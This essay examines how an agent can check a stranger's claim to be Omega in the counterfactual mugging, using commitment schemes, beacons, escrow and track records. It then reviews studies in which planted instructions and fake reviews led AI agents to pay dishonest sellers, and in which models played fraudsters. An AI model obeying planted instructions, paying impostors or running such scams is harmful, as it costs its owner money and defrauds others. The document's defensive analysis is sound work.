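A spending limit caps what an agent can lose to impostors, but it doesn't help the agent recognize a genuine predictor. The agent also needs evidence that a con artist would find difficult or expensive to produce. Evidence for one part of a stranger's claim doesn't establish the rest, since a stranger with a fair coin may still not have $10,000.

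### Tossing a coin with someone you don't trust

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice says he lost, he can't check whether she is telling the truth. Blum's solution is a commitment scheme, which lets Alice fix a value that Bob can't read yet and that she can't change later.

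1. Bob secretly picks two large prime numbers, each one less than a multiple of 4, and sends Alice their product, *n*.
2. Alice picks a random number, squares it, divides the square by *n* and sends Bob the remainder. This is her commitment.
3. Several numbers would have given the same remainder. Half of them are of one mathematical type and half of another, and Bob guesses which type Alice picked.
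4. Alice reveals her number, and Bob checks that it gives the remainder she sent. He wins the toss if he guessed the type correctly.

Suppose *n* is 21, which is 3 × 7, and Alice picks 2. She sends Bob the number 4. She would also have sent 4 if she had picked 5, because 25 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. Since 5 is of the other type, Bob can only guess which type she picked. If he guesses right, Alice could cheat by claiming that she picked 5, which she could find by trial and error because *n* is so small. With a large *n*, finding the second number is as hard as finding Bob's primes, since anyone who knows both numbers can work out the primes from them (here, 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7). Blum assumed that nobody could factor a 160-digit product within five years, though a modern version would need a longer one.

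The toss is fair only if Alice chooses her number before hearing Bob's guess and Bob guesses before seeing her number. Otherwise, the player who knew the other's choice could always win.

Alice also learns the result before Bob does, so if she dislikes it she could claim that his guess never arrived. Blum has both of them sign their messages so that a judge can make them finish the toss. An impostor in Alice's position would go quiet whenever the coin landed heads, so someone who has made a guess and hears nothing more should count the toss as heads.

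Nesov's listener made no guess, because Omega told them about the game only after the toss. An impostor could have played both Alice and Bob, then shown the listener a flawless record of their conversation. A listener in this position needs a coin that the asker had no part in tossing.

### Using a public source of randomness

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a randomness beacon, a service that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* suggests using it to pick officials for financial audits or to assign court cases to judges, where people might otherwise suspect a rigged choice. The beacon gives each string of bits a number, a time stamp and a digital signature. It also includes a fingerprint of the previous string, so even NIST can't change an old string unnoticed.

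Omega could announce in January that a listener's coin will count as heads if the last bit of the noon string on March 1 is a 1. Anyone could check the result later, even a listener who first heard about the game on March 2. But Omega has to publish the rule before noon on March 1. About half the bits in any string are zeros, so an asker who chose the bit after seeing the string could always pick one that made the coin tails.

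The beacon's operator might still know the bits early. In NIST's draft design, each string commits to random data for the next one, so some of that data must already exist. A corrupt employee could tip off an impostor, who would then announce only coins about to land tails. Omega could guard against this by also using drand, a beacon that the League of Entropy consortium runs jointly, and counting the coin as heads if the two beacons' bits differ. The coin is then fair if either bit is random and neither operator can choose its bit after seeing the other.

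### Coins that nobody hears about

Suppose an impostor publishes rules for 1,000 coins, one for each of 1,000 people. About 500 land tails. The impostor sends those people proof of the result and asks each of them for $100. It never contacts or pays the rest. All the proofs are valid, even though nobody could have won a prize.

Requiring proof of a fair coin therefore only halves the number of people an impostor can ask. If there would otherwise be 99 false requests for each genuine one, the requirement reduces them to 49.5 and raises the genuine share from 1% to about 2%. Even this gain almost disappears if the impostor can toss several coins for each person and mention only one that landed tails. With ten coins each, 1,023 people out of 1,024 will have at least one.

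A public register would help if the asker had to enter each game before the toss, with the listener's name and the rule for the coin, and the listener ignored any coin that wasn't listed. Ten entries for the same person would look suspicious. Anyone could also find the people whose coins landed heads and ask whether they had received $10,000. If they hadn't, the asker could say it had predicted that they would refuse to pay.

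### Sealing the prediction

The asker can rule out that excuse by sealing its forecast before the toss. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack* describes the usual method. In its example, someone wants to predict the scores of all 2,430 games in a baseball season without influencing them. They write the scores in a document and run it through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. They publish the fingerprint at once and the document at the end of the season, when anyone can check that the two match.

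Omega could do the same with the sentence "this listener would pay", but would need to add a long random number. Otherwise the listener could compute the fingerprints of "would pay" and "would refuse", see which one matched, and do the opposite. For the same reason, Omega should reveal the forecast only after the listener has decided.

An impostor can cheat by sealing both answers in separate documents and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right. If the hash function is weak, both documents can have the same fingerprint. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the result, and published the fingerprint of their forecast. CWI's *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* explains that they had made 12 different forecasts with the same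 fingerprint and could reveal the right one after the election. They did this to show that MD5, a hash function many people still used to check downloaded software, was no longer safe.

*Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2005) had already described how to publish a fingerprint first, then write the forecast after the event and add an ending chosen to make it match. A stronger hash function prevents both of these tricks, but not the use of two documents. To prevent that, the register should accept only one forecast per game. The asker could also use drand's timelock encryption, which makes a message readable by everyone at a set time, so if an impostor had sealed two forecasts, both would become readable.

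Sealed forecasts can also be used to estimate the predictor's accuracy. They can be scored only after tails, because after heads nobody finds out whether the listener would have paid. But if the coin is fair, the tails games are a random sample of all the games. Suppose the asker had forecast payment for 95 of 100 people who paid and for 5 of 100 who refused. Then *a* − *b* is 0.9, and the threshold for paying is 1.1%.

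A high score still doesn't show that a listener's policy affects the forecast, since the asker might be relying on what people wrote online a month ago. A better test for computer programs would be to toss a coin to decide whether each program's rule is to pay or refuse, let the asker examine the program, and see whether the forecasts match the rules. This would be much harder to do with people.

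### Putting the prize in escrow

Escrow means that a third party holds the money and releases it on agreed conditions. Blum wanted his judge to follow rules so exact that a computer could apply them, and an escrow service could work the same way. Omega deposits $10,000 and a sealed forecast before the toss, so it cannot change its mind after seeing heads. If the coin lands heads and the forecast is "would pay", the service sends the listener the money. Otherwise it returns the deposit.

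Each game needs its own deposit. An impostor who showed the same $10,000 to 1,000 people would owe prizes to hundreds of them but could pay only one. Separate deposits for those games would require $10 million.

An impostor could also deposit the full amount but forecast that everyone would refuse. It would never have to pay a prize, and could still ask for $100 after tails. The listener can guard against this by paying the $100 into escrow too. The program then opens the forecast and refunds the payment if the forecast was "would refuse".

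If these conditions hold and the coin is fair, impersonating Omega loses money. An impostor that forecasts payment pays $10,000 after heads and receives at most $100 after tails, so it loses at least $4,950 per game on average. One that forecasts refusal receives nothing.

The listener might still be wasting $100 if the asker is a rich eccentric who can't predict anything and forecasts payment for everyone. Escrow can guarantee that the payout matches the forecast, but it can't guarantee that the forecast depends on the listener's policy.

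### Looking at the asker's record

If there is no escrow, the listener can look at what happened to other people. Suppose an asker has played ten recorded games with people who would pay. A genuine predictor who never errs pays out each time the coin lands heads, so the chance of no payouts at all is

(½)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024.

An impostor that never pays is certain to have a record with no payouts. A listener who initially gave the predictor a 20% chance of being genuine should lower that to about 0.02% after seeing ten games without a payout, and refuse to pay. Five such games would be enough to lower it below 1%.

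In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader suggested replacing the guarantee of Omega's honesty with a memory of playing a billion rounds of Newcomb's problem with it. Another replied that people take only about ten million breaths a year, so anyone who remembered a billion rounds should suspect they were a simulation. But a much shorter record is informative.

The calculation assumes that all ten people would have paid, which is hard to establish for the ones whose coins landed heads, because nobody asked them. If they were programs with published rules, anyone could see that they would have paid. Otherwise, the listener has to rely on the sealed forecasts and how accurate they were after tails.

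A single real payout rules out an impostor that never pays, but an impostor can arrange payouts to its friends. It could register ten games with them, send $10,000 to each of the five whose coins landed heads, and get all the money back in private. The record would look the same as an honest predictor's, and the scheme would cost little more than the transfer fees.

Payouts to independent people are stronger evidence because those people keep the money. Five prizes cost an impostor $50,000, and the other five games bring in at most $500, so it would need to collect $100 from at least 495 more people to break even. It might still profit if thousands of agents would trust the record, so a limit on the total they pay any one asker would help here too.

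The listener also needs a way to tell that the recipients are independent. A beacon could choose them at random from a public list. If a tenth of the people on a long list were confederates, the chance that all five prizes went to them would be about 1 in 100,000. Somebody else has to supply the list, because an impostor could fill it with invented names.

Small amounts of cheating are harder to detect. Suppose an asker can foresee some tosses and avoids enough heads that only 20% of its games land heads. This raises the threshold for paying from 1% to 4%, but there is still an 89% chance of at least one payout in ten games. Over 100 games, the asker would pay about 20 prizes instead of 50, a shortfall that chance could hardly explain.

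### Does Omega have to lie?

These checks can also cause trouble for an honest predictor. When the coin lands heads, Omega needs to know what the listener would have done after tails. If it finds out by simulating the listener, it has to tell the simulated copy that the coin landed tails. One forum user concluded that the supposedly honest Omega is a liar, and that the argument for paying works only because the copy believes the lie. The user added that this made little difference to the arguments about the problem.

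Some readers denied that it was a lie. One said the coin in the simulated world really had landed tails, so Omega was talking about a different coin. Another suggested that in Newcomb's problem, Omega could tell people that either it is simulating them or it has already predicted their choice. Similarly, in the counterfactual mugging, Omega could say that either the listener is a simulation or the coin landed tails, which is true whether Omega is talking to the copy or to the real person. But even a CDT agent would then have a reason to pay, since it might be the simulation.

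Others said that Omega doesn't have to simulate anyone. For example, a programmer can look at a function full of pointless loops, see that its last line always returns 42, and predict the output without running it. A critic replied that a perfect prediction must account for everything that affects the output, and that a human decision about Omega involves much more of the mind than the equivalent of one last line.

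Even if Omega deceives only simulated copies, real listeners can still trust what it tells them. An agent that insists on checking the coin poses a greater difficulty. Suppose it pays only if it sees a signed beacon string that makes the coin tails. After heads, no such string exists. To find out what the agent would have done, Omega has to give the copy a forged string and make the copy's check accept it, or work out the answer some other way.

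A similar objection comes up in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, where the coin is a mathematical fact, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even. The user jacobt argued that if the digit is odd, the question of what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even has no answer, because a correct calculation would have shown that it was odd. If the agent doesn't verify the digit, jacobt added, "Omega can just lie to you".

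One commenter replied that the agent's program could have two parts, one to calculate the digit and one to decide whether to pay given the result. Omega could then read the second part and see that it pays on "even", without pretending that the digit is even. I think this is the most practical answer for software, and it works for beacon strings too. But it requires a program with a clear boundary between checking and deciding, which a human mind may not have.

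Another suggestion was for Omega to compare the proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and go with whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the digit is in fact odd, both statements are provable, because anything follows from a false assumption. A critic pointed out that there might be a very short proof that the digit is odd, in which case the agent could miss the prize through no fault of its own.

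An agent that can detect forgeries might try to exploit Omega by paying when the proof of tails is false and refusing when it is valid. If Omega predicts by showing a copy of the agent a forgery that the copy can detect, the agent wins the $10,000 after heads and keeps its $100 after tails, for an average of $5,000 instead of $4,950. But this is a terrible policy for an extra $50 per genuine game, because the agent would also pay every impostor whose proof was false and refuse only those who had tossed a real coin.

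### A version without deception

A commenter in another discussion described a game in which Omega doesn't have to deceive anyone. The game uses the 10<sup>10</sup>th digit of pi. At the start, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about whether the digit is odd or even, but later everyone can calculate it.

At the start, Omega estimates the probability *p* that the agent will pay $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd. Once everyone can calculate the digit, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability *p* if it is even. If it is odd, and only then, Omega asks for $1. The agent can check the digit before answering.

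If Omega correctly predicts that an agent will pay, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50. An agent that Omega correctly predicts will refuse gets nothing. The incentive is the same as in Nesov's problem, but Omega predicts while both results still seem possible and never has to show anyone a false proof that the digit is odd.

Omega can't make its estimate by running the later agent, because the game gives it too little computing power at the start. It has to reason about the agent less directly, and the commenter assumes that the estimate responds to the agent's policy. The agent can verify the digit itself, but without a sealed forecast it has only Omega's word for the value of *p*.

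The same timing would work with a beacon. Omega could seal its forecast of whether the agent would pay on tails before the beacon publishes its string, while tails is still possible. But if Omega made the forecast by simulating the agent, the simulated copy would still see a string that no beacon had published.

### What the checks can't establish

Every check moves some trust from the asker to somebody else. The listener has to believe that the beacon's operators didn't leak the bits, that nobody altered the register and that the escrow service holds the money. An impostor with enough at stake could set up its own escrow service, as swindlers make fake bank websites.

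Inspecting Omega's program wouldn't remove the need for trust either. One forum user pointed out that a dishonest superintelligence could present a forged program that behaved exactly like an honest one except in the case where it planned to cheat. A good record also leaves the need for trust, because someone who has honored a hundred small deals may be waiting to cheat on a large one.

The timing of the evidence also matters. If the listener learns before the toss that the coin is fair and the prize is in escrow, they can sign an ordinary contract to receive $10,000 after heads and pay $100 after tails, with the escrow service holding both sums. This contract requires no prediction, and the listener doesn't have to be updateless to sign it. A CDT agent that cares only about expected money would sign, because signing gives it an even chance of the prize.

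Updatelessness makes a difference only if the evidence existed before the toss but reached the listener afterwards. Omega would have to register the game in the listener's name, deposit the money and seal the forecast before the toss, without telling them. A listener who then receives a request for payment might reasonably wonder why someone with $10,000 to give away made all these arrangements but didn't contact them before the toss.

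## AI agents that handle money: exposure, test results and payment rules

A person who receives Omega's request can take a day to think or ask a friend, but some software now has to answer by itself. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in automated commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as a program that uses a large language model to plan and make its own transactions, holds money or payment credentials, and doesn't need a person to approve each payment. A large language model is an AI system that has learned to write by training on huge amounts of text. Some of these agents shop for their owners, while others manage cryptocurrency or pay other programs for data. Any of them could get a message from a stranger who claims to have tossed a coin and asks for payment.

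### Why the con suits software agents

Approaching a software agent costs almost nothing. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had language models play both sides of 1,200 conversations between a fraudulent seller and a buyer, at a total cost of $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. If an approach costs an impostor 1.5 cents, an agent can make it unprofitable only by paying fewer than one in about 6,600 requests for $100. The agent would then keep, on average, at most 75 cents of the $4,950 that each genuine game is worth. But a working fraud also needs an account that the platform doesn't delete and a way to move the money, which may cost far more than the conversation.

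The stranger also writes much of what the agent reads. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text, and it sometimes obeys commands that an attacker has planted in the message (prompt injection). Developers can train models to ignore such commands, but an Omega impostor offers an argument for paying instead of a command, and an agent that weighs arguments may find it convincing.

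Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents dealing with each other often already run on the same model family, partly because users choose from the few most capable models. An impostor's script that gets $100 from one agent may therefore work on thousands of others.

A stranger with access to the same model as an agent can find out in advance how the agent is likely to react, by sending the model Omega's story a hundred times and counting how often it agrees to pay. If it agrees 97 times, the stranger can honestly tell a deployed agent, "I predicted that you would pay," even though the coin and the prize are invented. A human listener would be astonished by such a prediction and might take it as a reason to believe the rest of the story. A software agent should give it much less weight, because anyone with access to the model can make the same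 prediction. At 1.5 cents per conversation, testing 1,000 different wordings would cost about $15, which a single payment would cover.

These rehearsals can be wrong, because the deployed agent may have private instructions that change its answer. According to Kundu and colleagues, two agents are exact copies only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. But a con artist doesn't need an exact copy, since a wrong forecast wastes only a message.

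A search of research preprints found no record of anyone trying this exact con on a deployed agent. Such a search could easily miss a case, because victims would probably report it to their bank rather than in a preprint, and might never realize they had been conned. The studies below therefore cover related deceptions.

### Agents that buy from dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. In one experiment, dishonest businesses used false credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or planted instructions. The researchers measured the average number of payments these businesses received, out of a possible three.

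Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the more forceful planted instructions led Gemini to make an average of 1.6 payments to the dishonest business in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse. Planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and false credentials and invented reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

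Even agents that resisted false claims were careless buyers. Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o always took the first offer without waiting to compare it with another. Such an agent could be hard to fool with a false certificate and still pay the first plausible asker without looking for further evidence. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions.

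Squire tested ten newer models on an advance-fee fraud, in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations and also played the buyer, following one of four descriptions that ranged from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Grok 4.7 refused to play the seller and Muse Spark often broke off to warn the buyer, but the other eight models played the seller in nearly every conversation, so impostors can find a model to do their talking.

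The guarded buyer was reluctant to send money to strangers and wanted some sign of a real person who could be found later. It paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the fraud, compared with 87% to 92% for the other buyers. Some sellers got past it by inventing names and phone numbers. Kimi K3 gave the guarded buyer a number 16 times, and the buyer paid every time. The buyer couldn't call the number because both sides could communicate only through the chat. This shows what happens if an owner tells an agent to ask for identification without giving it a way to check the answer. It doesn't show that the models were naturally gullible, since the guarded buyer's instructions said that a phone number would be enough.

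In some conversations, a model's training against planted instructions made it vulnerable to a seller's trick. Muse Spark, playing the seller, sometimes dropped its role and warned the buyer not to pay. In 35 conversations, the same model, playing the buyer, considered whether these warnings were planted instructions. In one of these, the buyer ignored the warning, the seller resumed its pitch, and the buyer paid.

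These studies don't clearly show whether newer models are safer with money. In the Microsoft experiment, Sonnet 4.5 did far better than the older GPT-4o, but GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were also fairly recent and did badly, so size and training probably matter as well as age. In the fraud study, buyers paid in only 22% of conversations where Claude Opus 5.5 played the seller, but the seller usually dropped the demand for advance payment, so the buyer had little to resist. Because the same model played both sides, Squire can't separate the buyer's caution from the seller's honesty.

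### Inspection, reputation and stakes

Buyers can also protect themselves by inspecting goods before they confirm a purchase. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated three second-hand markets with 100 agents each. After 30 simulated days, they copied each market and put one of five models in charge of 20 agents for another week. In each run, these 20 agents received ordinary instructions, deadlines to meet, or instructions to exploit other traders. Testing every combination of market, model and instructions took 45 runs.

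Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had said. Under instructions to exploit others, the share rose to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for the newer GPT-5.5 only from 13.1% to 16.2%. The platform still recorded 83% of all deals as complete, compared with 86% under ordinary instructions. The completion rate can therefore stay high even when a third of the sales are bad.

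Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if buyers had rejected every deal in which an inspection revealed a problem. Buyers would have rejected 356 of the 370 bad deals made under the exploitative instructions. Sellers would have earned an average of $18.18 a week instead of $33, only slightly more than the $17.65 they would have earned under ordinary instructions. This assumes that inspection always reveals the problem. It is also the best possible case for someone deciding whether to pay Omega, who can't inspect a prize in a branch that didn't happen the way a buyer can inspect a vacuum cleaner.

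Boasting worked less well than hiding defects. In the original markets, agents made 282 claims to other agents about their own reputations that the platform's records did not support. No agent acted on any of them. That is encouraging, but these agents could look up a trader's profile, and a stranger claiming to be Omega may not have one.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether sellers would be more honest with money at stake. All buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o. A seller made $4 by selling a good item honestly and $6 by passing off a bad one as good. In some markets, only buyers' ratings discouraged cheating. In others, sellers could also put $8 in escrow to back a claim of high quality, and a buyer could challenge a false claim for $1. A seller who lost a challenge had a net loss of $2.

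Over five runs of each market, counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 when sellers could stake money. Total sales rose from 357 to 461.6, so the counterfeit share fell from about 13% to 3%. Ratings alone did little to discourage cheating near the end. In the markets that relied on ratings, every seller told Lei and colleagues that they planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them.

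The size of the effect is uncertain, however. In later runs that added financial pressure and let sellers exchange messages, there were only 7.4 to 9.8 counterfeit sales with ratings alone. Under pressure from a price war, stakes reduced the average only from 9.8 to 8.0. All the results also come from one fairly old model.

The stake works because buyers find out what they bought and can challenge a lie. An Omega impostor could safely stake any amount on "I would have paid you after heads" if evidence against the claim could exist only in the heads branch. A stake would help only if it backed something a judge could check, such as a deposit and a sealed forecast made before the toss.

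### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

An agent could also pay because it understands and accepts the argument for paying. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset for studying how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems, in which somebody predicts or duplicates the agent's choice. Kundu and colleagues later used the dataset as one of several benchmarks for measuring how similarly two models decide. They credit Oesterheld's group with first finding that more capable models tend to favor EDT, and report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

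This trend doesn't imply that capable models would pay Omega, because an agent that follows EDT refuses to pay after tails. To predict whether a model would pay, we would need to know whether it reasons updatelessly.

The main experiment by Kundu and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. With one, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and each began cooperating every time somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten samples, but never at 100%.

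Many of the models that cooperated treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to calculate an expected value. An impostor would want an agent to treat a claim about its predictive skill the same way. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated even after hearing only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another experiment, Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise.

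In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the models chose before learning what the other player had done, so they had no coin result to disregard. The three sample questions that Kundu and colleagues reproduce from the 2024 dataset don't include a counterfactual mugging either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists the mugging among its proposed tests, but gives no results. The tester would tell a model that training will select only models that give a low-utility answer to a particular question, then see how it answers. Unlike in Nesov's problem, selection comes after the answer, so even a CDT agent might give the costly answer if it wanted training to select it.

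A better test would separate what a model believes from what it does with the belief. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) distinguishes a model that misreads a risk from one that prefers to take it, and argues that testers can tell them apart only by holding the belief constant. For the counterfactual mugging, testers could use Nesov's stakes, ask the model to maximize expected dollars, and tell it what share of identical requests are genuine. They could try shares of one in 1,000, one in 20 and 100%. A CDT agent would refuse every time, and an updateless agent that took account of impostors would refuse only at one in 1,000. A model that paid at all three shares would be ignoring impostors and would lose money as a result. None of the studies above reports such a result.

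### Casper's hypothesis

Someone might expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to see through Omega's impostors without any special testing. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argued that intelligence might not be enough. His hypothesis is that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness in how it makes decisions, which he calls an Achilles heel. Such a weakness has four properties:

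- Designers or training can introduce it.
- It remains in the system over time.
- It causes failures in unusual situations.
- It does little harm in ordinary ones.

One of Casper's examples is a counterfactual mugging with an honest predictor that can read the agent's source code, a cost of $1 and a prize of $10. Casper judges a decision theory by whether an agent would want to commit to it in advance, so he counts refusing to pay as a failure, though paying would be the failure if most requests came from impostors. An agent that had learned to pay "Omega" from examples in which Omega is always honest might have all four of his properties. The habit would do no harm during ordinary shopping, and an agent that paid an impostor would never see a broken promise that could correct it.

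Casper also discusses what kinds of training would produce such an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behavior based on the rewards its actions bring. Common methods credit each action only with present and future rewards, so the agent learns to refuse, because paying after tails brings no reward. Casper suggests that crediting each action with all the rewards from its episode, including earlier ones, would teach a form of updateless behavior.

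Training through rewards can teach an agent to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the rescue and the payment belong to one episode. It would probably fail in the counterfactual mugging. After heads, the agent gets $10 without taking any action that training could credit, and after tails it does better by keeping its $1. A method that compared whole policies by their average results over many tosses would favor paying, since paying is worth $4.50 per game. But language models also learn from what people write, including arguments for paying Omega, so a model might learn to pay without playing the game.

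Research since 2020 gives the hypothesis some indirect support. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* found that models with similar scores on standard benchmarks had different attitudes to risk, and that the differences persisted across three tasks. So greater ability at ordinary work doesn't guarantee a particular attitude to a gamble. The bias towards first offers appeared in both strong and weak models, but it is a poor example of an Achilles heel because it harms ordinary purchases too.

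*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes long, adversarial conversations with leading models about claims that the models had firmly rejected. In autumn 2025, every model eventually accepted such a claim or suspended judgment. Some newer models, tested a few months later, resisted social pressure that had worked on earlier ones, but they too gave way to arguments about knowledge or about the discussion itself. The study looked for at least one conversation in which each model gave way, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use. The continuing weakness fits Casper's view that capable systems can fail against adversaries. But if a model can lose a firm belief during an argument, it might lose a disposition to pay in the same way, in which case the disposition would not be stable.

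The hypothesis is also difficult to refute, because it is only that highly capable systems can have such weaknesses. One clear example would confirm it, but however many models refused impostors, another might still pay. For an owner, a model's good performance at other tasks is weak evidence of how it would answer Omega's request, and the model may stop following an instruction to refuse after a long argument.

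### Permission to pay

Payment systems for agents can impose limits that don't depend on what the model believes. Mao and colleagues describe four levels of autonomy. At the first and lowest, the agent only gives advice. At the second, it makes types of payment its owner has approved, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At the third, it makes a wide range of payments, and people review them from time to time. At the fourth, people set only general goals and constraints.

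Several new standards support such limits. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has identity checks for agents, spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's permission. Other systems hold payments in escrow until an evaluator judges the work. As of early 2026, many of these standards were still drafts or had few users. Mao and colleagues also repeat an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform had made over $3 million in transactions with each other without escrow or verification.

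These systems can verify that an owner allowed an agent to pay and that the money went to the right account, but not that whoever asked for the money would have paid out if the coin had landed heads. An impostor who persuades an agent with permission to pay will therefore receive a properly authorized payment. The owner still needs a rule for deciding which claims justify a payment.

### A payment rule in six steps

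The rule below combines these limits with the checks and calculations from earlier sections. The agent follows the steps in order and refuses a request that fails any of the first four.

1. **Authority.** Has the owner explicitly allowed payments of this kind? Permission to buy office supplies doesn't cover the counterfactual mugging.
2. **Identity.** Does a source that the asker doesn't control confirm who the asker is and who owns the receiving account?
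3. **Independent evidence.** Do public records and an escrow service that the owner already trusts confirm that the coin, the forecast and the deposit were in place before the toss?
4. **Threshold.** Among requests with the same evidence, is the genuine share greater than the cost divided by the prize, after adjusting for the predictor's mistakes?
5. **Spending cap.** Would the payment keep all copies of the agent within their shared limit for such requests?
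6. **Referral to a person.** If the payment would exceed the cap, or if the records conflict, the agent asks a person to decide and sends nothing in the meantime.

The agent checks its authority to pay first because that check is the easiest and its result isn't open to argument. An agent without permission can refuse before it considers the argument for paying. Payment software outside the model should enforce both the authority check and the cap, so that a stranger who persuades the model still can't bypass them.

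The agent should check the stranger's identity before the evidence because a name lets it look up a record, although someone with a verified name can still lie. It should find the registry and the escrow service through its owner's list, not through links in the stranger's message. The guarded buyer made the same kind of mistake when it accepted a phone number from the person it was supposed to identify.

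### Testing the rule on true and false requests

A rule that refuses everyone never pays an impostor, so it would get a perfect score on a test that contained only impostors. A fair test also needs genuine requests. Squire similarly recommends that people running fraud tests look at what happened to the money, not just count refusals.

In an invented example, an agent receives 10,000 requests for $100, each with a claimed prize of $10,000. Only 50 are genuine, and these come from perfect predictors that use fair coins. All 10,000 fall within the agent's authority. The identity check passes 45 genuine requests and 1,990 false ones. The evidence check then passes 40 genuine requests and 20 false ones.

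The $3,000 spending cap covers 30 payments. If requests arrive in random order, about 20 payments go to genuine predictors and ten to impostors. The agent refers the other 30 requests to a person, who approves 18 of the 20 genuine requests and one of the ten from impostors. The predictors take the whole procedure into account, including the person's decisions.

| Rule | Impostors paid | Genuine requests refused | Average gain or loss |
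|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 9,950 | 0 | −$500,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 50 | $0 |
| Check identity only | 1,990 | 5 | +$246,500 |
| Check identity and evidence | 20 | 10 | +$394,000 |
| Use all six steps | 11 | 12 | +$375,100 |

The last column counts one $10,000 prize for each genuine request that the rule pays. Paying an impostor costs $100, and refusing a genuine request costs an average of $9,900. The full rule makes 11 mistaken payments, which cost $1,100, and 12 mistaken refusals, which cost $118,800. Only the $1,100 would appear on the owner's bank statement, so an owner who adjusted the rule based on it would probably make the rule too strict.

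The cap and the referrals reduce the average gain in this test by $18,900, but they are worth having in case the other numbers are wrong. Suppose someone learns to forge the evidence and sends 100,000 false requests that pass every check. The cap would reduce the agent's loss from $10 million to $3,000, and the agent would refer the other 99,970 requests to a person. Nobody could review so many properly, so the software should also limit referrals and stop all such payments when they suddenly increase.

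The number of genuine requests is the least certain figure. If all 10,000 requests were false and passed the checks at the same rates, the agent would pay 20 impostors and lose $2,000. At those rates, the rule breaks even if about one request in 40,000 is genuine. An owner who thinks genuine predictors are rarer than that should withhold authority at the first step, which costs nothing and means the agent doesn't have to run the checks.

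Impostors would also adapt, and once they learned how the evidence check worked, the number of false requests that passed it might rise from 20 to 200. Owners would have to repeat the test with new false requests, and stage some genuine games with small prizes to see whether the agent refused those too.

### One request for $100

Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a small company gets a message from someone who claims to have played a game in the company's name. The coin was the last bit of a public beacon's noon string on March 1, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The sender says the bit was 0, asks for $100, and claims that an escrow service had been holding $10,000 for the company in case of heads.

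The agent would refuse immediately under its usual permissions. But suppose the owner has set aside $3,000 this year for counterfactual muggings. The agent looks up the sender in a business registry and finds a real firm that owns the receiving account. It downloads the beacon string and confirms that the last bit was 0. It also finds an entry from February in the public register, with the company's name, the rule for the coin and a sealed forecast.

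The message also links to an escrow service that displays a deposit of $10,000. The request fails the evidence check because this service isn't on the owner's list and no listed service has a record of the game. Refusing makes sense even though much of the story was true. In the test, only five of the 1,975 requests that passed the identity check but failed the evidence check were genuine. At that rate, about 0.25%, the expected prize is about $25, well below the $100 cost.

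Suppose a service on the owner's list did confirm the deposit. The request would then belong with the 60 that passed both checks, of which 40 were genuine. The expected prize would be about $6,667, well above the threshold. If the agent had already spent $2,700 of its $3,000, it could pay without asking anyone. It should pay into escrow, in case the sealed forecast turns out to be "would refuse".

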